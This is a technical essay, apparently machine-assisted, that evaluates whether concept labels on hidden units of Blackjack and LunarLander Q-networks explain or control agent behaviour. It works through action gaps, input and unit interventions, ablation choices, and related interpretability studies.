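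Switching off unit 13 changes the action by a wide margin. The agent would stick on 6, although no single card can take that hand over 21. Any activation below about 1.5 is enough to change the action. For unit 17, the activation has to fall below about 0.43.

Of these three units, unit 28 has the best-fitting label (0.92) and is the only one whose removal leaves the action unchanged. Unit 13 has the worst-fitting label (0.79), and its removal has the largest effect. Three units are too few to establish a pattern, but unit 28 shows that a well-fitting label does not guarantee that the unit controls the action.

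The three predictions differ greatly in how much error in the network's Q-values it would take to make them wrong. The prediction for unit 28 fails only if the network underestimates the gap at 20 by more than 1.17, a very large error in a game where the reward lies between −1 and 1. The prediction for unit 13 fails if the network overestimates the advantage of hitting on 6 by more than 0.69. An error of 0.05 is enough to make the prediction for unit 17 fail, so that prediction is little better than a guess.

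A good average score would not rule out errors of that size. Song used REINFORCE, which adjusts action probabilities directly, to train an agent on a casino version of Blackjack that also allows doubling and splitting. After a million hands the agent lost an average of 0.047 per hand, compared with 0.002 for perfect play, yet its preferred action was the best one in only 46% of the 4,600 possible situations. A DQN should do better on the simpler game, which has only 280 states, because it can apply what it learns from one hand to similar hands, while Song's agent had to learn each situation separately. But a DQN also has little experience of some actions. For example, once it has learned to stick on 20, it hits on 20 only when it explores at random. Running the trained network on all 280 states and reading off its Q-values would show whether it makes such errors.

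### One label, five different gaps

The label of unit 28 is equally true of hands of 17, 18, 19, 20 and 21. The gap differs between these hands, so the same edit can have different results. In the table, unit 28 is assumed to have an activation of 2.044 on all five hands, although Jiang and colleagues report this value only for 20. The values of hitting come from applying the recursion to Zirbel's values.

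| Hand, against a nine | Value of sticking | Value of hitting | Gap | Gap with unit 28 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | −0.423 | −0.554 | +0.131 | −0.307 |
| 18 | −0.183 | −0.617 | +0.433 | −0.004 |
| 19 | 0.288 | −0.716 | +1.003 | +0.566 |
| 20 | 0.758 | −0.851 | +1.609 | +1.172 |
| 21 | 0.939 | −1.000 | +1.939 | +1.502 |

Switching off the unit would make the agent hit on 17, leave it almost indifferent on 18, and change nothing on the other three hands. A reader couldn't tell these cases apart from the label alone. It doesn't give the size of the unit's push, which depends on the unit's weights and activation, or the gap, which depends on every unit in the layer.

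The differences between the gaps also limit what editing a weight can do. Making the agent hit on 20 by raising unit 28's weight for hitting requires an increase of more than 1.609 / 2.044, or about 0.79. If the unit is equally active on all five hands, any increase that large also makes the agent hit on 17, 18 and 19, though an increase just above 0.79 still leaves it sticking on 21.

### How much of the change from 20 to 14 passes through unit 28

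When the player's hand changes from 20 to 14 against a nine, the best action changes from sticking to hitting. The true gap falls from +1.609 to −0.112, a change of 1.721. In the network, the change in the gap is a sum with one term for each penultimate unit:

change in gap = Σᵢ [w(stick, i) − w(hit, i)] × [φᵢ(new state) − φᵢ(old state)]

Unit 28 goes from 2.044 to zero, so its term is −0.437. For a network near the true values, that is about 25% of the total, and the other 63 units supply the rest. (The reported activation at 14 is −1.030. If the network somehow used that number without a ReLU, the share would be about 38%.)

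Unit 28's quarter of the change is enough to decide the action at 14. If the unit kept its activation of 2.044 when the hand changed to 14, the gap would be +0.325 instead of −0.112, and the agent would stick. An activation of a little over 0.52 would be enough. Whether a unit controls the action depends on the state as well as the unit. Near the true values, turning unit 28 on at 14 changes the action, but turning it off at 20 does not.

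The same calculation for the other two units uses the second state Jiang and colleagues report for each, where the label is false and the unit is inactive.

| Change of state | Unit | Change in the true gap | Change through the unit | Unit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand from 20 to 14, against a nine | 28 | −1.721 | −0.437 | 25% |
| Dealer's card from nine to five, hand of 15 | 17 | +0.290 | +0.120 | 41% |
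| Hand from 6 to 17, against a nine | 13 | +0.381 | +0.937 | 246% |

The last share is above 100% because unit 13 moves the gap further than the whole network should. If the network is near the true values, its other units must together move the gap by about 0.56 in the opposite direction. Unit 28 is probably not one of them, because its label becomes true at 17 and it favours sticking. The remaining units would then have to offset even more, and the published labels do not show which units these are.

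### Why the gap is often small

Hitting on 20 in blackjack busts in twelve cases out of thirteen, so the gap between the Q-values of sticking and hitting is large. In many other tasks, one action makes little difference. A Q-value assumes the best possible play after the first action, so the gap measures only how much expected return a single mistake loses.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating cake gives a reward of 1, but half the time it also sends the agent to a permanently bad state, which lowers the expected return by 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. The Q-value of eating cake is therefore −ε and that of abstaining is 0, so the action gap is ε. An estimation error only slightly larger than ε can make the agent eat cake at every opportunity. It then loses more than ε in total,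 because it repeats the mistake until it reaches the bad state.

The best and second-best actions can have very similar values. Wang and colleagues trained a network on Seaquest with Double DQN, a variant of the usual training procedure. The gap between the two values averaged about 0.04 in the states the agent visited, while the average state value was about 15. They point out that a little noise in the updates can reorder the actions and abruptly change the agent's behaviour.

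An edit to a unit can have the same effect as this noise. When the gap is 0.04, switching off a unit with an activation of 2 can change the action if its output weights for the two actions differ by just over 0.02. Many units could meet that condition, including units whose labels have nothing to do with the decision. A changed action is therefore weak evidence for a label when the gap is small. The change also lowers the network's estimated value by only 0.04 out of 15, although the new action may lead the agent into different states.

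Some training methods widen the gap on purpose. In advantage learning, which Bellemare and colleagues adapted from work by Baird, the training target for an action is lower than usual by α × [V(s) − Q(s, a)], where V(s) is the highest Q-value in the state and 0 ≤ α < 1. The greedy action keeps its usual target because the term in brackets is zero, while the targets for the other actions fall. If the network could represent the Q-values exactly, every gap would grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − α), so α = 0.5 would double it. In an episode of Space Invaders, the gaps were much larger than those of an ordinary DQN. Across 60 Atari games, the median improvement in score was 8.4%. Later work, such as *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022), also aimed to widen the gap.

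Wider gaps between a network's Q-values would make it harder to steer with a small edit, but would also make an edit less likely to change an action by accident. The Q-values for rejected actions would no longer estimate the reward those actions bring, so comparing them with a table of true values, as for Blackjack, would not work.

LunarLander probably resembles Seaquest more than Blackjack in this respect. Its Q-values can be large, since a solved episode scores at least 200 points. The gaps between them can still be small, because each decision fires an engine for a single step and the agent can usually correct a poor choice at the next one.

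## Tests that change the input state

Jiang and colleagues' evidence for their labels comes from tests that change the input state. They report four such tests, and for each they give one unit's activation and the agent's action before and after the change.

| Change to the state | Unit | Activation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander: horizontal position from 0.27 to −0.24 | 5 | 4.00 to −4.48 | left engine to main engine |
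| Blackjack: hand from 20 to 14, against a nine | 28 | 2.044 to −1.030 | stick to hit |
| Blackjack: hand from 6 to 17, against a nine | 13 | 2.042 to −6.891 | hit to stick |
| Blackjack: dealer's card from nine to five, hand of 15 | 17 | 1.069 to −0.921 | hit to stick |

Jiang and colleagues looked for units with strong connections to particular actions, such as unit 5 for the left engine. They then altered a feature mentioned in the unit's label, making the label false while keeping the state valid. Each time, the unit switched off and the agent picked a different action. In the LunarLander test, they changed only the horizontal position. The height stayed at 0.26, the horizontal velocity at −0.13, the vertical velocity at −0.30, the angle at 0.13 and the angular velocity at −0.04, with both legs in the air.

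The later version of the paper concludes that the labels capture the agent's true decision logic. The first version also presents the tests as a means of control, and sets out to check "whether manipulating these neurons' activations leads to predictable behavioral changes". But all four tests manipulate the state, and the activations change as a result. The paper also says that the pattern holds for continuous actions, although all four tests use the Q-networks and none uses the PPO agent.

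### What a good player would do anyway

These tests could have refuted a label. If unit 28 had stayed active on a hand of 14, its label would have been wrong about that hand, whatever the unit's output weights were. Input tests also keep the network in conditions it was trained for. A hand of 14 against a nine is ordinary, so it produces a combination of 64 activations that occurs in play, whereas setting one unit's activation directly may produce a combination that does not.

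In Blackjack, however, the change in activation provides little information beyond the label's Jaccard score. The game has only 280 states and the labelling program drew 10,000 samples, so it almost certainly scored the labels on these same hands. The change in action is new information, but it doesn't show which unit caused it. If the published labels are right, changing the hand from 20 to 14 switches off both unit 28 and unit 60. Changing the hand from 6 to 17 switches unit 13 off and unit 28 on, so the result would support an explanation based on either unit.

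Another problem is that good play requires all three changes of action. The best move is to stick on 20 and hit on 14 against a nine, to hit on 6 and stick on 17, and to hit on 15 against a nine but stick against a five. Jiang and colleagues describe their agents as near-optimal, and such agents would change their action in these tests even if the labelled unit had no influence.

The change of action is only weak evidence that unit 28 controls the choice, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the agent takes the best action in 95% of states. Even if the unit has no influence, the agent has about a 90% chance (0.95 × 0.95) of sticking on 20 and hitting on 14. If the unit controls the choice, that chance is at most 100%. Observing the change therefore multiplies the odds that the unit is in control by at most 1/0.90, or about 1.1. Three such tests, treated as independent, multiply the odds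 by at most about 1.4.

The same calculation isn't possible for the LunarLander test because the best action is unknown. Jiang and colleagues say that the network "appropriately adjusts its control strategy" to the new position, but that description would fit a switch to the right engine as well as one to the main engine. Nor can we predict from the label which of the two the network would choose. Switching off unit 5 removes some support for the left engine, but which of the other three actions then has the highest Q-value depends on the whole layer.

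### Hands that separate a label from the best action

In each Blackjack test, the best action changes along with whether the label is true. A more informative test would change only one of them. For example, if the player holds 20 and the dealer's card is changed from nine to five, unit 17's label, "dealer shows 7 to 10", becomes false, but sticking remains the best action. The unit should switch off if it responds to the dealer's card, but should be inactive in both states if it responds to hands on which hitting is best.

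The next table gives one hand for each combination of label and best action, and marks the two hands that Jiang and colleagues used for each unit. The hands have no usable ace unless noted.

| Unit and label | Label true, hitting best | Label true, sticking best | Label false, hitting best | Label false, sticking best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28: sum is 17 to 21 | 17 with a usable ace, against a nine | 20 against a nine (used) | 14 against a nine (used) | 14 against a five |
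| 17: dealer shows 7 to 10 | 15 against a nine (used) | 20 against a nine | 8 against a five | 15 against a five (used) |
| 13: sum is 6 to 10 | 6 against a nine (used) | none | 14 against a nine | 17 against a nine (used) |

The most useful hand for testing unit 28 is probably 17 with a usable ace. One more card cannot take this hand over 21. The recursion used earlier for the true Blackjack values gives −0.150 for hitting and −0.423 for sticking, so a good agent should hit. Unit 28 should still be active if its label is right. If the unit is active and the agent hits, the result is consistent with the label and shows that other units can outweigh this one.

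Unit 13's label is true for hands of 6 to 10, where hitting is always better than sticking because one card cannot take the hand over 21. An experimenter can check whether the unit stays off on 14, where the label is false and hitting is still best, but there is no legal hand on which to test whether it turns on when the label is true and sticking is best.

Jiang and colleagues also describe unit 28 in two ways. Its label covers sums from 17 to 21, but the text of the first version gives the range as 18 to 21. The change from 20 to 14 fits both descriptions, and only a hand of 17 would distinguish between them. An edit to unit 28 is also most likely to change the action on that hand.

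### Two labels that pass the same test

The LunarLander test has a similar weakness, since unit 5 has a different label in each version of the paper. The formula in the first version is true in either of two cases:

- the horizontal position is not between −0.25 and 0, the angle is not between −1 and −0.15, and either the horizontal velocity is between −0.4 and 0.2 or the position is between 0.25 and 0.4;
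- the angle is between 0.15 and 1.

The later version's text gives only the dominant term of the new label, X4, which means a horizontal position above 0.23. Both the old formula and X4 are true at 0.27 and false at −0.24, so the test supports them equally. At a position of 0.10, with the other variables unchanged, the old formula is true and X4 is false. Running the network once on that state would show which describes the unit better.

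The velocity interval in the old formula is printed as −0.4 to 0.2, but it may be missing a minus sign before 0.2, which complicates this comparison. The labels of other units use narrower intervals, such as −0.4 to −0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2. The table shows what each reading implies.

| Position | Velocity | Angle | Old formula as printed | Old formula with −0.2 | X4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
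| 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.13 | true | true | true | active |
| −0.24 | −0.13 | 0.13 | false | false | false | inactive |
| 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.13 | true | false | false | not reported |
| 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.13 | true | true | false | not reported |
| −0.24 | −0.13 | 0.16 | true | true | false | not reported |

The labels differ for the state in the last row under either reading. That state differs from one that Jiang and colleagues tested by only 0.03 in the angle. The remaining terms of the later label could change its value in some of these states, so a fair test would need the complete formula.

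The two reported activations allow a guess about the third row. If the activation changed linearly as the lander moved from 0.27 to −0.24, it would be about 1.2 at a position of 0.10 and reach zero near 0.03. That would favour the old formula as printed. But a ReLU network is only piecewise linear, and its slope can change anywhere, so the activation may reach zero at a different position. Recording the activation at positions across the whole range would locate the crossing point.

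### Changing more than intended

Moving the lander from 0.27 to −0.24 also changes whether it is heading towards the pad, which the label doesn't mention. The lander is drifting left, with a horizontal velocity of −0.13, so it is moving towards the pad when it is to the right of it at 0.27, and away from the pad when it is to the left at −0.24. Its distance from the pad hardly changes. Unit 5, or the agent as a whole, may be responding to the change in whether the lander is on course.

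*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) calls this kind of change a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from causal modelling. Such an intervention is meant to measure the effect of one thing but unintentionally alters other relevant things too. The paper's example is teleporting the agent to a new position, as the LunarLander test does with the lander.

Fat-handed interventions differ from two other kinds of change to a game's image. A distortion, such as added noise, alters the pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving intervention, such as mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry, alters the state of the game but preserves the concept of interest. Whether a change counts as fat-handed depends on which concepts the experimenter wants to hold fixed.

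A mirrored state would be a good control for unit 5. The experimenter would reverse the signs of the lander's horizontal position, horizontal velocity, angle and angular velocity together, so that a lander approaching the pad from the right would instead approach it in the same way from the left. The unit should switch off if it responds to being on the right of the pad, but stay on if it responds to drifting towards the pad from either side.

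Input tests have the advantage of keeping the network on plausible inputs, but when a task's variables depend on one another, this can mean changing several concepts at once. In the first version of the paper, for example, unit 19's label is "either leg touches the ground". An experimenter could test this label by switching on one of the leg-contact variables while the lander is high in the air. Only one concept would change, but no real landing produces such a state, so the network's response may mean little. Bringing the lander down to the ground gives a realistic state but also changes its height and usually its speed.

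### Explanations of Atari agents under the same kind of test

Atrey and colleagues drew these distinctions to test saliency maps, which are heat maps of how strongly each part of the screen affects an agent's output. People interpret these maps much as they interpret unit labels. For example, they take a bright patch over a gap in the Breakout wall as evidence that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

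Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims of this kind in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. For two of those three claims, Annasamy and Sycara changed the game. They placed an extra pellet beside a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent ignored it and repeated its actions from training. They also inverted the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships.

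The other 43 claims include some well-known findings, such as Zahavy and colleagues' observation that a Seaquest agent mistakes a diver for an enemy, and Wang and colleagues' account of what the value and advantage streams respond to in Enduro. Atrey and colleagues cite the Seaquest observation as unfalsifiable, because it is unclear what experiment could show that a network had not "misunderstood" a diver.

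To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues split each one into the salient concept, the representation the agent has supposedly learned, and the resulting behaviour. They then edited the game's state using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that allows such changes. Their agents used A2C, a training method that produces action preferences and a value estimate instead of Q-values.

Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall of bricks sideways in Breakout. An agent that had learned to recognise tunnels should give a tunnel similar salience wherever it is. Instead, the salience weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the wall did not restore the original pattern. The paper shows this in plots without a summary statistic, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The result is evidence against a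 general concept of a tunnel, but the agent could still have learned to recognise tunnels in the places where it usually digs them. A unit's label can likewise be too broad, naming a general concept when the unit responds only to some cases of it.

The second game was Amidar, in which the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's sprite, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and compared the resulting change in reward with the change in salience. The table gives the correlations for object saliency, a method that hides one object at a time and measures the effect on the output.

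| Change to the displayed score | Correlation between change in reward and change in salience |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Set to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 |

Over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs, each change altered the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the salience of the score stayed close to its original course. The agent therefore depends on the displayed score, which a human player could ignore, but the saliency map does not show how. The paper describes all but one of the correlations as statistically insignificant, but its results table shows that only the correlation of 0.041 is insignificant. This error does not change the conclusion, because even the strongest correlation accounts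 for less than 8% of the variance.

A third test concerned the enemies in Amidar, which looked more salient when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between distance and salience was weak or inconsistent for most of the five enemies. For the fourth it was −0.275 (p < 10⁻¹⁷), which on its own would look like good evidence that being closer makes an enemy more salient. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer to the player and further away, the fourth enemy's correlation shrank to −0.028, and none of the five correlations differed significantly from zero.

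### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Saliency maps are still widely used. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that apply them and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their role in the field as mainly exploratory. More recent experiments do edit the state, and two are relevant to the problems with the Blackjack and LunarLander tests.

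*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) discusses two rival explanations of how agents play Pong, that they follow the ball or that they follow the opponent's paddle. Importance maps for trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent follows the ball. But the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. In the ordinary game, a concept explanation could easily mislabel a unit that tracks the opponent's paddle as one that tracks the ball.

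To test whether a Pong agent relies on the ball or the opponent's paddle, Blüml and colleagues overwrite the game's memory so that the opponent stays still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This puts only a player that relies on the opponent's paddle at a disadvantage. Earlier work had found that agents' performance drops when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently. Keeping the opponent still serves the same purpose as placing the lander at 0.10, where two labels that usually agree differ.

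Blüml and colleagues built more than 224 such variations across 33 games, most of them meant to make the game easier. On 15 games with one variation each, human players improved on 13 and did worse on two. IMPALA, which held up best among the deep agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. The comparison with people suggests that the altered games are not simply harder, but a network could still fail because the altered screen is unfamiliar, regardless of which object it relied on before.

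The other experiment deals with explanations that succeed because the evaluator already knows the task. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) used different rewards to train three agents in Crafter, a survival game with many possible goals. One agent seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Two of these agents can take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so a plausible account of good play is not enough to explain either agent's choice.

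FAX uses a language model to draft an explanation of an agent's decision and split it into separate claims. It then tests the doubtful claims by editing the state and running the agent. To score an explanation, a second step derives five predictions from it, each giving the action expected in an edited state. A prediction is right if the agent takes that action. Over 41 scenarios, predictions from FAX's explanations were right 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best other method. Accuracy was 17% without the claim-testing step and 18% when the language model only reflected on its draft.

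Part of this advantage may come from the design, since both FAX and the scoring rely on editing states. Kim and colleagues also point out that each explanation generates its own test states, so the tests may be easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims. FAX treats a claim as refuted if removing the feature claimed to be critical leaves the action unchanged. When a Q-network's action gap is large, this rule would reject features that do affect its Q-values. Checking the Q-values as well as the action would avoid this.

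Kim and colleagues also measured how well a language model could explain a classifier's predictions from prior knowledge, without tools for examining the classifier. On three familiar data sets, about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model scored 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5, and FAX scored 0.70. They then removed the most important feature from each data set and retrained the classifiers, so that prior knowledge was a less reliable guide. The language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the results table, or 0.68 according to the text, while FAX scored 0.71.

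In Blackjack, the equivalent of that general knowledge is basic strategy, which is enough to predict all three changes of action that Jiang and colleagues report. An agent that plays unusually would be a harder test. Suppose an experimenter trained a new Q-network with a fee of 0.2 for each card the player takes. Against a dealer's nine, hitting on 14 is normally better than sticking by only 0.112, so the fee would make sticking the best action. Changing the hand from 20 to 14 should then switch off any unit that detects "17 or more" but leave the action unchanged. The new network would have its own units and labels, and knowing ordinary Blackjack strategy would no longer be enough to predict its behaviour.

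## Tests that change the unit itself

Jiang and colleagues' tests change the input, so every unit in the network can respond at once. A unit intervention isolates one unit by setting its activation by hand. In the penultimate layer, replacing the activation φᵢ(s) with a value v gives new Q-values:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + w(a, i) × [v − φᵢ(s)]

The common interventions differ only in the choice of v.

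| Intervention | Replacement value v | What an experimenter can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Setting to zero | 0 | whether the action depends on the unit being active |
| Setting to the mean | (1/n) Σₖ φᵢ(sₖ), the average over n sampled states | whether the action depends on the unit departing from its usual level |
| Clamping high | a constant near the top of the unit's range | whether strong activity is enough to produce an action |
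| Interchange | φᵢ(s′), the unit's value in another real state s′ | how much of the difference in behaviour between s and s′ passes through the unit |

Holding a unit at zero or another fixed value is usually called ablation, as Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) explain in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of work on language networks. Whether any of these edits changes the agent's action still depends on the action gap.

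### Removing a unit's activity and inserting it

A unit is necessary for an action in a given state if removing the unit's activity stops the agent from taking that action. It is sufficient if inserting the activity makes the agent take the action in a state where it otherwise would not. Someone changing the agent's behaviour needs a necessary unit to stop an action and a sufficient unit to produce one.

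Neither finding implies the other. Removing a unit may change nothing because other units have a strong enough effect in the same direction. Inserting a necessary unit's activity into a new state may also change nothing, because its effect depends on other units that are inactive there.

The three Blackjack units with published activations would probably each show a different pattern. The table compares the earlier results for switching each unit off with the reverse edit, which inserts the unit's activity into a state where it is normally off. It again uses the true Blackjack values, and a positive gap means sticking is better.

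| Unit | Activity removed from | Gap after | Action | Activity inserted into | Gap after | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 20 against a nine | +1.172 | still stick | 14 against a nine | +0.325 | hit becomes stick |
| 13 | 6 against a nine | +0.687 | hit becomes stick | 17 against a nine | −0.807 | stick becomes hit |
| 17 | 15 against a nine | +0.048 | hit becomes stick | 15 against a five | +0.098 | still stick |

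Unit 28 is sufficient for sticking on 14 but not necessary for sticking on 20. Unit 17 is necessary for hitting on 15 against a nine but not sufficient for hitting on 15 against a five. Both results for unit 17 depend on small margins. Unit 13 is necessary for hitting on 6 and sufficient for hitting on 17.

These results hold only for the hands in the table. If the experimenter inserted unit 13's activity on a hand of 20, the Q-value of sticking would still be 0.67 higher than that of hitting. So a claim such as "unit 13 makes the agent hit" is incomplete without the hands for which it is true.

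### Swapping the whole layer

An experimenter can also apply the interchange intervention to many units at once. If every penultimate unit takes its value from s′, then for every action

Q′(s, a) = bₐ + Σᵢ w(a, i) φᵢ(s′) = Q(s′, a)

An agent that holds 20 would then act exactly as it does on 14. It would do so whatever labels the units had, so success with the whole layer is not evidence for any label. The same is true of every complete hidden layer in a plain feed-forward network, because all information about the state must pass through that layer to reach the output.

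A unit's share of the change is the informative quantity. For the change from 20 to 14, unit 28's share was about 25%. The shares of all 64 units must add up to 100%, so the average is 1.6%, and unit 28's share is about sixteen times that. But shares can be negative or above 100%. For another change, unit 13's share was 246%. If many units have large shares with opposite signs, 25% may not be unusual. Listing all 64 shares would show whether it is.

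Removing a whole layer's activity is similarly uninformative about single units. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train Atari agents, some with image-processing layers whose random weights stayed fixed during training. In these agents, at most 11 of the 64 units in the next layer stayed active in Pong, but more did in more complex games, such as 42 in Space Invaders. Norton then set all the active units to zero in six Pong agents. Every agent's score fell to −21, the worst possible, whether it had 5 active units or 64.

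Norton takes this as confirmation that the active units carry everything the agent needs. But when these units are all set to zero, the later layers receive almost the same numbers whatever is on the screen, so the agent can't react to the ball. In Freeway, a game about guiding a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, one agent scored 22.0 before the same edit and 21.9 after. An agent that always presses "up" earns about 65% of the best reward in that game. So the edit shows whether an agent needs to see the screen, but not what any single unit contributes.

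### How the replacement value can decide the result

Setting unit 28 to zero gives it the value that goes with a hand below 17, so zero is not a neutral replacement. Using the unit's mean instead can give a different result. Suppose unit 28 has an activation of 2.044 on every hand from 17 to 21 and zero on the others. Those hands make up 36% of the possible states, so the unit's mean is about 0.74.

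| Hand, against a nine | Gap before | Gap with unit 28 at zero | Gap with unit 28 at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −0.112 (hit) | −0.112 (hit) | +0.045 (stick) |
| 17 | +0.131 (stick) | −0.307 (hit) | −0.149 (hit) |
| 18 | +0.433 (stick) | −0.004 (hit) | +0.154 (stick) |
| 20 | +1.609 (stick) | +1.172 (stick) | +1.329 (stick) |

On 14, setting unit 28 to zero has no effect because it is already off. Setting it to its mean switches it partly on, and the agent sticks. Two experimenters could therefore both ablate the unit and disagree about whether it affects play on 14.

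*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) found a much larger difference in a language model that plays chess. Before choosing a move, the model computes four internal vectors in place of some of its written reasoning. Kshirsagar replaced these vectors in 100 positions and counted how many of the model's moves were legal. The table gives the results before and after a stage of reinforcement learning.

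| Content of the four vectors | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector, computed from 30 other positions | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of matching magnitude | 48 | 60 |
| Exact zeros | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the vectors with zeros was very damaging, but the other two replacements also removed the vectors' content and did no measurable harm. The zeros were probably so damaging because the model had never received such an input in training. On its own, the test with zeros would have suggested that the model relied heavily on the vectors' content.

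A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever it is inactive, so zero is an ordinary value for most Q-network units, though less so for a unit that is active in 95% of states. Even an ordinary value can create an unusual combination. For example, clamping unit 28 to 2.044 on a hand of 14 combines the rest of the layer's pattern for 14 with a signal for "17 or more". The 280 Blackjack states produce at most 280 patterns across the layer, and an edited layer will rarely match any of them. Interchange interventions have the same problem, since they guarantee that the unit's value occurs in some state but not that the whole pattern does.

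In the penultimate layer, the effect of an unreal pattern is still exactly predictable, because only a weighted sum follows. But it is hard to draw conclusions about ordinary play from that effect, because training fitted the output weights only to real patterns. Editing an earlier layer is riskier, because the pattern passes through more ReLUs and may activate units that are inactive in both real states.

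### Information that a network encodes and information that it uses

A label that fits a unit well shows only that the unit encodes information about a concept, and the network may not use that information. Huang and colleagues credit Antverg and Belinkov (2022) with this distinction.

Most methods for interpreting units do not test whether the model uses those units to make predictions. Of the twelve kinds of method compared in the survey by Sajjad and colleagues, only ablation and methods that estimate each unit's contribution connect a unit to the model's prediction. The other ten include Mu and Andreas's overlap method, on which the Q-network labels are based, and the ranking that Antverg and Belinkov used, which orders units by their average activation when the concept is present.

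Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the concepts that GPT-4 had assigned to its units, in labels that fit poorly on fresh inputs. They wrote sentences that the model completes correctly and whose completion depends on a concept. For example, the model should continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They recorded a unit's activation on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, then inserted that activation while the model processed the original sentence. If the unit carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the edited model gives the answer that matches the inserted activation.

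The tests covered six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. Each concept had two tasks, with 256 sentence pairs per task. Huang and colleagues ranked the units by how confidently GPT-4 had labelled them with the concept, then edited the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%. For comparison, they edited random units and, separately, the units whose activations correlated most strongly with words for the concept.

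On most tasks, units chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones. Units chosen by labels for numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than units chosen by correlation. Huang and colleagues therefore found no evidence that the labelled units carry their concepts to the output. They also found no task in which editing a single unit changed the answer as expected. In the first layer, the 20% of units with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of units.

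The labels' poor result may be partly due to their poor fit. Choosing units by correlation also relies on fit, and it did find influential groups, so fit can help locate influential units. The much smaller Blackjack network is also a better place to look for influential single units, since unit 28 alone may account for a quarter of a change.

Another difference is that swapping a whole layer can fail in GPT-2 XL, where edits to the middle and later layers had an effect only when they covered several consecutive layers. Information in a language model can bypass one of these layers, but in a Q-network it has to pass through the penultimate layer.

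Interchange accuracy would also need an adjustment for a Q-network. With only two actions, the two states in a pair often have the same greedy action, and an edit that does nothing then counts as a success. If a Blackjack agent sticks in 40% of states, two randomly chosen states share an action 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), so a unit with no influence would score 52%. Using only pairs with different greedy actions would lower that unit's score to zero.

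### Concept edits that worked in image classifiers

Edits guided by concepts have been more successful in image networks. In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (2025), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for units whose activations separate images with a given concept from images without it. They calculated the median activation of each of these units in both groups of images. Setting all the chosen units to their medians for images with the concept should make the network act as if it had detected the concept, and setting them to their medians for images without it should make the network act as if it had not.

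De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's main test used drawings of trains and a network that recognises one type of train with about 99% accuracy. Formal rules define the types, so the correct answer after each edit is known. For example, a train with both a passenger car and a reinforced car belongs to the target type. If the picture shows a passenger car but no reinforced car, inserting "has a reinforced car" should change the network's answer. They also tested edits that should leave the answer alone, which would expose an edit that just pushes the network towards one answer.

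| Concept | Units edited | Inserted, should not change | Inserted, should change | Removed, should not change | Removed, should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Has a passenger car | 21 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| Has a reinforced car | 18 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| War train | 11 | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The percentages show how often the network gave the expected answer. Each edit changed only 11 to 21 of about two million units. The replacement value mattered here too. With the same method of selecting units, the network gave the expected answer in an average of 98.0% of cases when the replacements were medians, and 89.7% when they were values computed with the help of a second network.

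de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used a separate set of images to find how many units to edit for the best result, so they chose the units partly for their effect on the output. This is a sensible way to build a control, but it means their success rates do not show how often a unit labelled only by fit would work. Jiang and colleagues did not select their labelled units this way.

Another experiment shows that inserting one concept may not remove a concept that contradicts it. An empty train has no passenger cars, so inserting either concept should remove the other. When de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite inserted "empty train" into images of trains with passenger cars, the internal signs of a passenger car disappeared in 95.6% of cases. When they inserted "has a passenger car" into images of empty trains, the internal signs of an empty train disappeared in only 2%.

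Editing one unit in a Q-network's penultimate layer cannot change the other units in that layer, because units in the same layer do not feed into each other. In LunarLander, switching on the unit for "both legs touch the ground" would leave a unit for high altitude unchanged.

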